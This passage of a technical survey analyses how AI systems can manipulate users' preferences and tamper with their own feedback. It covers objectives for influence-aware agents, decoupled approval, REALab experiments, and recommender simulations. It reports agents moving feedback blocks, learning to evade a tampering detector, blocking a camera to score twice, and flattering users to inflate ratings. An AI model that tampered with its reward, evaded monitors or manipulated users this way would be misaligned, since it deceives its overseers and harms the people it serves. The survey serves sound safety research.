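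One could accept this result and argue that long contentment makes up for a bad start. This assumes that well-being adds up over time and that the two selves rate on the same scale, and both assumptions are contested. The original Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating. If he lowered his −100 far enough to outweigh the later gains, the conspiracy theorist could raise his +100 in response, and they could go on like this indefinitely.

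Adding up each moment's ratings can override a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose the initial self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, and influence produces a second self that rates them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the second gives every option 20 more points. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15, whereas influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The three-day assistant is another example, because its user rated help above flattery both before and after the compliment.

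### Holding a person to their first opinion

If the original Bob rates every step, the best policy is to leave him alone, which seems right. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, the same rule makes it show him conspiracy content at every step and pull him back if he recovers his old outlook. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, because Bob's new feedback will reflect the conspiracy beliefs that the system has maintained.

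Lock-in can also affect people who want help changing. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot that learns a reward model from him while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Training on that model teaches the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would later have questioned them.

Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. Judged by his initial preferences, the best plan is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him, although his later self rates every further step at −10. The assistant would choose the same plan if that rating were −1,000.

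The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of the poetry. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that does slightly better because it ignores later changes to its reward function when planning. It replans at each step with its current reward function, so it would push Derek into poetry but stop encouraging him once he hated it.

### Eight possible objectives

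Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, xₜ is the step (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and R(xₜ; θ) is the rating that self θ gives it. P₀ and P_π are probabilities under inaction and under the policy π. Under each objective, the system maximizes the expected value of the sum shown. Bob starts with his original outlook, and the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | What the system maximizes or satisfies | Bob | Derek |
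|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θₜ) | influence | leave alone |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θ_H) | influence | encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θ₀) | leave alone | encourage poetry |
| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R(xₜ; θ) | leave alone | encourage poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θₜ), provided P_π(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) = P₀(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1}) | leave alone | leave alone |
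| Myopic reward | R(xₜ; θₜ) for the next step only | leave alone | encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(xₜ; θ*) for a chosen self θ* | depends on θ* | depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ, with no such policy better for one self and at least as good for the rest | leave alone | leave alone |

Real-time reward lets each self judge its own moments, and initial reward lets the first self judge them all. Final reward lets the last self judge them all, on the theory that people's judgements improve over time. It permits any influence that the last self endorses, even if earlier selves objected. Even with a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. In Derek's case, the system encourages poetry until the last step and then stops, so that Derek admires poets again when he judges the whole run.

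Natural-shift reward rates each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time without the system. A user can therefore outgrow an opinion at their own pace, which avoids some lock-in. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the system still pushes him into poetry. The objective also does not reward helping someone develop better preferences than they would have developed on their own.

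Constrained real-time reward lets the system please people in the moment only if their cognitive states evolve as they would have without it. This excludes influence by definition, so it would rule out most teaching and therapy, where the purpose is to change the person. In most of the examples, the only policy left is inaction.

A myopic system leaves Bob alone because it would lose 100 points on the first exposure, but it still influences Derek because his ambitious self approves of the first step towards poetry. Privileged reward permits whatever the chosen self wants. This works if the designer chooses the self well, but deciding which self should count was the original problem. Derek's case also shows that a system can turn a person into a different self by faithfully serving one of their selves.

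ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable", requires every self the person could become to consider the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. This permits influence that all the selves welcome, and it doesn't require their ratings to share a scale. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. As a cook, Taylor would prefer cooking, and as a teacher, teaching, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

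ParetoUD is too cautious. Every reachable self has a veto, so one unlikely self can block a change that all the others want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule would often recommend it. The claim that inaction always satisfies the rule is not quite right, because inaction always passes the first test but fails the second in Taylor's case. Their practical complaint is fair, because ParetoUD recommends inaction for both Bob and Derek. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

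### Which objectives existing training resembles

Recommender systems trained on clicks by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's outlook at the time. So does TAMER, a method in which a person rates an agent's actions as they happen. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, is closer to initial reward, as is Everitt and colleagues' design that ignores later changes.

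Carroll and colleagues match natural-shift reward to their own 2022 recommender simulation and to one version of path-specific objectives. They match privileged reward to methods that correct people's feedback for bias, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are their own proposals.

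Reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models can be classed under two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is one token (a word or part of a word), it resembles final reward, because the rater judges the response after reading all of it and may already have been persuaded by it. If a step is one turn of a conversation, it resembles myopic reward, because training normally scores one response at a time.

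The correspondence is loose, as this double entry suggests. It assumes that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that different people change in the same ways, and that training covers the states and people the system will meet later. The token version also assumes that each rater starts every response in the same frame of mind. Without these assumptions, the learned reward function mixes the judgements of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues treat such a mixture as a privileged reward that may not belong to any actual self. The comparison can help identify which kind of influence to look for in a system, but not how much of it there is.

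### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers have given conflicting advice about planning horizons. Krueger et al. (2020) argued for keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives for influence. Farquhar et al. and Everitt et al. gave examples in which influence is rewarded within one step, and Chen (2019), describing YouTube's recommender, suggested that a longer horizon can remove some incentives. Carroll et al. reconcile these positions by separating three effects.

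A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an agent that trains on five-step runs can't carry out a plan to do so or discover that it works. Longer runs make such plans possible, and the shorter ones remain available.

A longer horizon also gives influence more time to pay for itself, as it did for the rated assistant. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁, who starts in θ₀. The process has finitely many states and no randomness. The person can enter θ₁ only through a particular influence action, which the agent is able to reach, and can never return. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run from that starting point, and let s₁ be the state of the world just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε >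 0,

r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, at any sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences the person.

The proof works because reaching θ₁ causes a fixed loss, while the gain continues at every later step. The theorem gives no general figure for how long the horizon must be. Strictly, it doesn't cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, but the trade-off in his case is the same.

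The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include losses that a short one leaves out. Clickbait is the main example. Suppose a user gives an honest article 3 points and clickbait 5, but gives whatever follows clickbait only 1. A planner with a one-step horizon serves clickbait. A planner with a two-step horizon starts with the article, because an article followed by clickbait is worth 8 points, while clickbait followed by anything is worth 6. If it plans two steps ahead again after each item, it keeps putting off the clickbait and never serves it. If the interaction ends after two steps, it serves clickbait last.

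Krueger and colleagues' advice therefore suits influence that takes time to carry out or to produce benefits, but not influence whose benefits come early and drawbacks come late. The same system may have opportunities for both. Extending a recommender's horizon to discourage clickbait could give it an incentive to encourage addictive habits, which take longer to form.

The incentive to influence can both rise and fall as the planning horizon grows, even for a single kind of influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal at two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. In another example, which they call contrived, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd.

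Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on the watch time of the whole session. Because that prediction included what the user and the recommender would do afterwards, each choice was less myopic than it looked.

If the developers repeatedly deploy such a system, record the sessions and retrain the predictor on them, they alternate between estimating the long-run value of the current policy and using those estimates to improve it. Reinforcement learning uses the same procedure, which converges on the policy with the highest long-run score if the predictions are accurate enough. The system's effective horizon is then as long as the longest horizon in the metric. On real platforms, prediction errors, changing audiences and filters that add variety may weaken this effect, but Carroll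 and colleagues leave open by how much.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influence

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energized, she values a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

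These ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's, so any objective based only on them must treat the two cases alike. Maximizing real-time reward means nudging Diana and turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while maximizing initial reward means leaving both alone. Many people would want the nudge for Diana but not the conspiracy content for Bob, and no such objective can produce both outcomes.

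One objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases, such as Bob coming to believe falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could ever elicit everything relevant in the form of rewards. Their formalism also cannot directly represent a person's opinion about the change from one self to another. A person may be glad to change their mind after hearing a good argument but object to being worn down, even if both lead to the same opinion.

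Philosophers have not settled which self should judge. Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate their whole life from no particular point in time, but rejected this as a practical possibility because every evaluation is made at some moment. Paul and Sunstein (2019) propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it left them better off. Pettigrew (2022) objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that justifies it, and asks for the person's approval both before and after the nudge.

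Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's, and the same is true of nudging Diana, given the ratings above. Pettigrew's test uses a person's overall values, which also give weight to their other selves, so a tired Diana who cared about her later self might consent. ParetoUD extends the same idea from single nudges to whole policies, but it lets every self the person could become veto a policy.

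ParetoUD and the definition of influence both compare a system's actions with inaction, but what counts as inaction is often unclear. A social media feed, for example, has to show posts in some order. Researchers studying how algorithms amplify content have compared these algorithms with newest-first feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

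Even a clear baseline may be a bad standard. For example, a person left alone may remain addicted, and a system that helped them recover would count as influencing them. Kanwal and Tran argue that intervention may be necessary in such cases to preserve a person's agency. For an educational system, they suggest that a human tutor could be a better baseline than minimal intervention.

Some recent work looks at what caused a preference to change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral judgement, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which designers might want it to ignore. Designers could reweight the feedback if people's later answers reflect fuller deliberation, or use training methods that tolerate noise if the answers merely fluctuate. The distinction is harder to apply when the system supplies the information people deliberate over.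 *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that researchers still know little about how far modern AI agents can reshape people's preferences.

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP but don't look for a single correct objective. Their system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One limit is a budget for influence, measured against a baseline policy π₀ that the designer chooses:

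Δ(t) = d( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] ), with Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

Here d measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies. B limits the total divergence, and δ_max limits it at any one time.

Suppose politics would make up 30% of a reader's interests under the baseline, and a recommender raises this to 35% and keeps it there. The recommender uses 5 points of its budget every week, so a budget of 25 points runs out after five weeks, even though the reader changed only once. The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. If a recommender is equally likely to push a reader towards either political extreme, the average may not change and Δ(t) may be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the full probability distributions.

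Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits forbids a system from increasing the expected factual error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This limit could distinguish the two cases that the ratings could not, since conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. Applying it requires someone to judge which beliefs are false, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is limited. The limit also doesn't cover a system that changes what people value without telling them anything untrue.

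Kanwal and Tran's other limits concern conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, whether the person endorses the outcome at the end, and whether the system keeps options open when it is unsure what the person wants. The endorsement test has the same weakness as final reward, because a converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Protecting him therefore depends on the influence budget and the limit on false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the baseline, the size of the budget and the measure of error.

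## Experiments with a feedback channel the agent can alter: decoupled approval

Most remedies so far require designers to write down what a system maximizes and then hold part of that calculation fixed. This is hard in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network keeps adjusting to whatever feedback reaches it. Decoupled approval instead changes how the agent collects feedback. The agent chooses one action to carry out and separately chooses an action for the overseer to judge, so an action that distorts the judgement earns no credit for doing so. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the feedback was a physical object the agent could push around.

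### Approval-directed agents

*Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that appears on Arbital, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hugh rarely has to rate anything in practice, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

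The drawback is that Arthur only does things that look good to both of them. It won't play a brilliant chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder. Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should rate risky behaviour badly unless Arthur knows it is safe, and should give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses.

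Arthur could learn to predict Hugh's ratings from examples. Christiano argues that Arthur wouldn't try to manipulate the ratings, because it looks for the action that Hugh will rate highest and doesn't plan how to raise his ratings. Christiano adds that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects to do, since its behaviour affects what Hugh says later.

This dependence can lead the assistant to choose the action the user values less. Suppose again that the rated assistant's compliments add 2 points to any rating the user gives that day, and that the user really thinks help deserves a 6 and flattery a 5. If the user rates only what the assistant has just done, an accurate predictor will predict 7 for flattery and 6 for help, so the assistant will flatter.

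### Learning about one state from another

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how little an agent can learn when there are no limits on how its feedback may be wrong. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

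They measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with the best agent that knows its environment. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. This is because each environment has a mirror image, in which a true reward of x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both environments. If it earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one, it earns 20 in the other.

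Limiting the corruption to a few states doesn't necessarily help. An agent may treat the observed rewards purely as evidence about the true ones and still do almost as badly as possible, because it can't find out which states are corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while in that state. Everitt and colleagues call a corrupt state "self-aggrandising" when its observed reward is high and no observation from another state contradicts it.

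Their remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent receive information about one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, and at most one of them corrupts what the agent hears there. If the agent hears in both states that the first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1, this must be true, because a false report would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent would hear about each state only while in it, so it could rule out just one of the four combinations of rewards.

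More generally, suppose at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state. The agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can get information about each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, in which case a majority vote always gives the right answer. A user's change of mind may not fit the assumption that at most q states are corrupt, because the change can persist in every later state.

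### The corrupt feedback decision process

Uesato and colleagues use a formal model called a corrupt feedback Markov decision process, or CFMDP:

μ = ⟨S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c⟩

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and γ is the discount factor. The function p gives the probabilities of the starting states, f gives the probabilities of the next state, and r is the true reward function. K is the set of questions the agent can ask its overseer, D is the set of possible answers, and c is a corruption function.

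At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a and submits a query k. The overseer's true answer is δ(s, k). The action changes the state to s′, and the agent receives c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), which may differ from the true answer. The agent never sees r, which is used only to measure its performance.

Kumar and colleagues, who developed the model alongside the REALab platform, define the true reward for a personal assistant by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. Any change the assistant later causes in the user's preferences therefore counts as corruption, even one the user might welcome.

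For decoupled approval, the query is an action and the answer is the overseer's approval of it. The agent optimizes this approval myopically, with γ = 0. The theory also assumes that corruption is additive and query-independent:

c(s′, k, d) = d + c_{s′}

Here d is the true answer and c_{s′} is an offset that depends on the new state. The agent's action can therefore change the offset, but the offset is the same whichever action the agent asks about. A button that adds 10 to every score is one example. The formula doesn't cover a fault that replaces every score with a 10, which would leave the agent nothing to learn from.

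### The algorithm and its proof

The simplest way to prevent an action from distorting its own rating would be for the agent to describe the action and wait for a score before taking it, but a person would then have to answer before every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by making the query independent of the action.

Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters θ to make well-scored actions more likely. The decoupled version works as follows:

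1. Set the starting values of θ.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy π_θ(· | s). Independently draw a query k from the same policy.
4. Carry out a, which brings the world to state s′.
5. Receive the possibly corrupted approval of the query, d̃ = δ(s, k) + c_{s′}.
6. Change θ to θ + α d̃ ∇ log π_θ(k | s), then return to step 2.

The learning rate α controls the size of each change, and ∇ log π_θ(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. If the agent asked about the action it took, so that k = a, this would be the ordinary policy gradient method for approval.

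The proof takes two lines. Corruption depends on a and the query is independent of a, so the expected update splits into two parts:

E[ d̃ ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[ c_{s′} ] × E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ]

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1:

E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ] = Σ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

On average, the agent therefore learns what it would learn from a channel it could not alter. If k = a, the offset depends on the query, so the expectation no longer splits.

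The assistant whose compliments inflate ratings by 2 is a numerical example of this. The table gives the score it receives for each combination of action and query.

| Action taken | Score when asking about help | Score when asking about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| help | 6 | 5 |
| flattery | 8 | 7 |

Under ordinary approval learning, the assistant receives only the scores of 6 for help and 7 for flattery, so it learns to flatter. Under decoupled approval, let p be the chance that the action taken is flattery. Queries about help then score 6 + 2p on average, and queries about flattery score 5 + 2p, so help scores 1 point higher whatever p is. An assistant that starts out flattering half the time will receive inflated scores on half its days, but it will still learn to help.

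The guarantee applies only on average. Individual updates still contain the offset, so corruption adds noise. A neural network may also converge to a suboptimal policy even when the feedback is perfect.

### A hidden correlation in Q-learning

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning. Drawing the action and the query separately was not enough, because the policy changes during training and affects both.

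Suppose the assistant picks flattery with probability 0.9 for 100 days, then with probability 0.1 for another 100 days. The action and the query are independent on each day. But of about 100 queries about flattery, 90 come from the first period, when ratings are inflated by 1.8 points on average, and only 10 from the second, when the average inflation is 0.2. Flattery therefore gains 1.64 points on average and appears to be worth 6.64. Most queries about help come from the second period, so help gains only 0.36 and appears to be worth 6.36. The assistant would conclude that flattery is better.

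The correction is to divide each update by the probability of its query, which makes updates larger for unlikely queries. Both periods then have equal weight, so help and flattery each gain 1 point and help leads again, by 7 to 6. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with this correction, the differences between the learned values converge to the differences in true approval if the environment is finite and the corruption doesn't depend on the query.

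They checked this in a tiny environment with one desired action and one corrupting action, training each method 100 times from random starting values. Decoupled Q-learning favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Decoupled Q-learning without the correction did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning did so in none.

A broader test used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Uesato and colleagues counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true reward its overseer, another trained program, would have earned. The decoupled policy gradient agent succeeded in all 1,000 environments, and the ordinary policy gradient agent succeeded in 35% of them. The environments were built so that corruption was query-independent, which is the theorem's main assumption, so the result confirms the theorem but does not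 test that assumption.

### The apple-gathering test

REALab removes the separate channel through which a simulator normally delivers rewards, and instead stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks in a three-dimensional world. The overseer's program writes a score by moving one block, and the agent reads it from the blocks' positions. If the agent shifts the block that the program moves, it corrupts the feedback for one time step, while shifting the other block corrupts all later feedback too.

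In the main task, the agent moves through a large room, which it sees in first person. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple is worth 10 points but ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. The large apple is behind a locked door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor.

Uesato and colleagues trained most of the agents for about 100 million steps. They then evaluated the agents on 5,000 episodes and reported averages over two training runs. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

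| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

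The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate shows how often an agent tampers by accident. The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often. Decoupled Q-learning did somewhat worse, possibly because the correction is less effective when a neural network estimates the values.

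There were only two runs, but each approval agent's tampering rate differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the drop from 18% to 6% is unlikely to be noise. The difference in returns, 13.4 versus 13.7, could easily be noise.

The tampering rates also depend on the layout of the room. Kumar and colleagues report that they adjusted the distance between the blocks and the apples because agents often failed to discover that they could tamper when the two were far apart. The 78% figure shows that a standard agent can learn to tamper, but it is weak evidence of how often one would do so elsewhere. An assistant that constantly talks to its overseer may discover tampering more easily, because it already has to predict the overseer's reactions.

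### What myopia and decoupling each contribute

The ordinary approval agents were myopic but not decoupled, and they tampered far less than the standard agent. With a one-step horizon, they had no reason to walk across the room towards a block. They collected apples until their route brought them next to a block, then grabbed or threw it for an immediate gain in score. In one recorded episode, the agent went on to finish the task.

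Myopia alone may therefore be enough when every opportunity to tamper lies far from the route the overseer approves of. Decoupling matters when an opportunity lies on that route. It cut tampering from 26% to 12% in the Q-learning agents and from 18% to 6% in the policy gradient agents.

The comparison with the standard agent overstates what myopia achieves. The approval agents also received much better feedback, from a network that had already learned how to solve the task. The experiment did not include an agent that was myopic and trained on ordinary rewards, which would have separated the two effects. (Such an agent would probably have struggled with the door, since standing on a sensor earns nothing at the time.)

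A single step can also be a large action. A personal assistant might choose between whole emails or instructions to other software, and one choice could set off a series of events that ends in tampering. Uesato and colleagues expect approval to work best with large actions, because people can judge them more easily than individual motor commands. A short horizon offers less protection when actions are large, so decoupling becomes more important.

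### Why the penalty failed

An alternative is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded 50%.

In testing beforehand, the detector caught a separately trained standard agent in every episode in which that agent tampered. Adding the detector to the agent with secure rewards cut accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. But an agent that trained against the detector with insecure rewards eventually learned to move the blocks in a way the detector often missed. That agent tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46% of episodes.

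The detector's record against the earlier agent was a poor guide because that agent had never had a reason to hide its tampering. A penalty for detected tampering leaves the reward for undetected tampering intact, so training favors whatever tampering the detector misses. The agent took longer to learn to tamper undetected than to tamper openly, so developers who checked early might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

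*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) raises the same objection for cases where nobody knows what to look for, such as when trying to tell whether a system has influenced its users' preferences. It argues for feedback on individual steps over final outcomes.

Decoupled approval requires less of the overseer. Rohin Shah points out in the Alignment Newsletter that the overseer only has to avoid rewarding tampering when the agent asks about it. If an assistant proposes to overwrite the file that stores its satisfaction scores, the user just has to see that this wouldn't help with anything, without having to recognize it as tampering.

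Even this weaker condition can fail. In a second task, where agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, the approval network had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval agents, decoupled or not, then tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for standard reinforcement learning. With a network that had not learned this, agents often tampered on the same task. Decoupling protects the overseer's judgement from the agent but does not improve a bad judgement, so Uesato and colleagues recommend combining it with detection.

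### When an action raises approval of itself

The weakest point in the theory is the assumption that corruption affects all queries equally. Suppose a compliment makes the user fonder of compliments, so that they rate flattery 9 instead of 5, but leaves their rating of help at 6. If the assistant flatters on a fraction p of days, decoupled queries about flattery average 5 + 4p, while queries about help stay at 6. The assistant therefore learns to flatter more if p is above 1/4, as when it flatters every other day and flattery averages 7. If it flatters only one day in ten, flattery averages 5.4 and it learns to help.

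Uesato and colleagues suspect but have not proved that a guarantee might survive if such actions are rare enough at every stage of training, which fits this example. They consider the assumption of query-independence too strong for many real settings and say it does not strictly hold in REALab either. The blocks were still a fairly easy test for decoupled approval because, according to Kumar and colleagues, moving them can shift all later scores by a constant but cannot permanently raise the scores of particular actions.

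Changes in a person's preferences often favour particular actions. Bob came to love conspiracy content after seeing it, but he didn't start rating everything higher. If asked about content he hasn't just seen, he would still rate conspiracy theories highly. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly list decoupled approval as a method focused on reward tampering. It is more likely to work against a change that raises all of a person's ratings than against the kind of user tampering that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe.

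### Approval from people

The approval in these experiments came from a network trained on the true rewards rather than from a person, and the network gave feedback instantly and consistently at every step. A person judging one action every ten seconds without a break would need almost 32 years to judge 100 million actions. Other approval-based methods need far less feedback. Uesato and colleagues cite work in which agents learned the Atari game *Bowling* and simple levels of *Minecraft* from under 15 minutes of human feedback, though without decoupling.

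Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder. A user who received help today can say whether it was useful, but to evaluate flattery instead, they would have to imagine what a day of it would have been like. People may make systematic errors when they do this, and the theory assumes that they don't.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests a learned substitute for perfect approval. It uses a small gridworld from *MONA* (2025), a study of myopic agents with far-sighted approval. In this gridworld, an agent can block a camera and then score twice for one task. In the original results, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exploited this 91.5% of the time, while a myopic agent with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

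Heath trained two classifiers to predict intended behaviour and cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original study, so it had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn to cheat. The agent also couldn't alter the approval, so the experiment tested the quality of a learned overseer rather than decoupling.

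### Permanent damage and new situations

REALab puts the blocks back after every episode, but Shah notes that real tampering may be permanent, and that decoupling only helps a learner after it has tried the tampering action by accident. Not reinforcing the action is enough if each attempt does a little harm, but if one attempt permanently overwrites the reward function, the agent never gets another accurate score to learn from.

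The experiments also leave open how the agents would behave outside their training environment. The convergence proof covers finite tables of states and actions, where what an agent learns about one state does not carry over to others. A neural network generalizes across states, so a policy that never gained from tampering in training might still tamper in an unfamiliar environment. Uesato and colleagues suggest analysing simpler kinds of generalization first.

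### From trained policies to planners

The agents in REALab had no explicit world model to plan with, and decoupling protected them because the learning rule credits each score to the query and never to the action. A planner could undo this protection. If it aimed only to receive high scores, it would flatter, because it would see from the table of the assistant's scores that flattery adds 2 points whatever the planner asks about.

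A planner that followed Christiano's rule would instead use the table to predict how the user would rate each action on a day without compliments. It would find a rating of 6 for help and 5 for flattery, so it would help. Shah expects that removing the incentive to tamper could do more for systems that reason than for those that learn by experience, because a system that reasons might never take even the first tampering action.

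Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes this as moving the overseer inside the agent's evaluation of plans. A plan to brainwash the overseer gets a low score because the overseer who judges it hasn't been brainwashed yet. Byrnes compares this to a person who wants an honest friend's respect and feels ashamed just thinking about winning it by a trick.

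Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. A capable planner might have to evaluate billions of plans, so a learned imitation must replace the real overseer, and the planner may favour plans that the imitation and the overseer would judge differently. The imitation also knows no more than the person it imitates. If a plan depends on physics that the overseer has never heard of, their approval is a poor guide to whether it will work.

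## Experiments with simulated users of recommender systems

In the REALab experiments, the agent could corrupt its feedback only by moving blocks around a room. In simulations of recommender systems, the agent can instead influence simulated users, whose tastes change in response to what they see, usually according to rules the researchers wrote.

### Better predictions or more predictable readers

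A news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score well by making better predictions or by making its readers easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own input data. For the news recommender, this can happen because unpredictable readers leave or because the remaining readers' interests change. Only a change in interests can count as user tampering. Some shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning system changes its own data by preventing crashes.

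In their terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to act on it, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. A recommender that learns only from the next click may have an incentive that stays hidden, because the later benefits don't affect its training. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether changing the training procedure, but not the reward, could reveal the incentive.

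The experiments include two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Holding one prediction just above 0.5 gives an average loss of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other.

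The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −½ | −1 |
| cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. Constant defection therefore earns −½ per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. Cooperation represents giving up immediate reward to change the environment for later reward, so a learner with a one-step horizon passes the test by defecting.

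### How an outer training loop reveals an incentive

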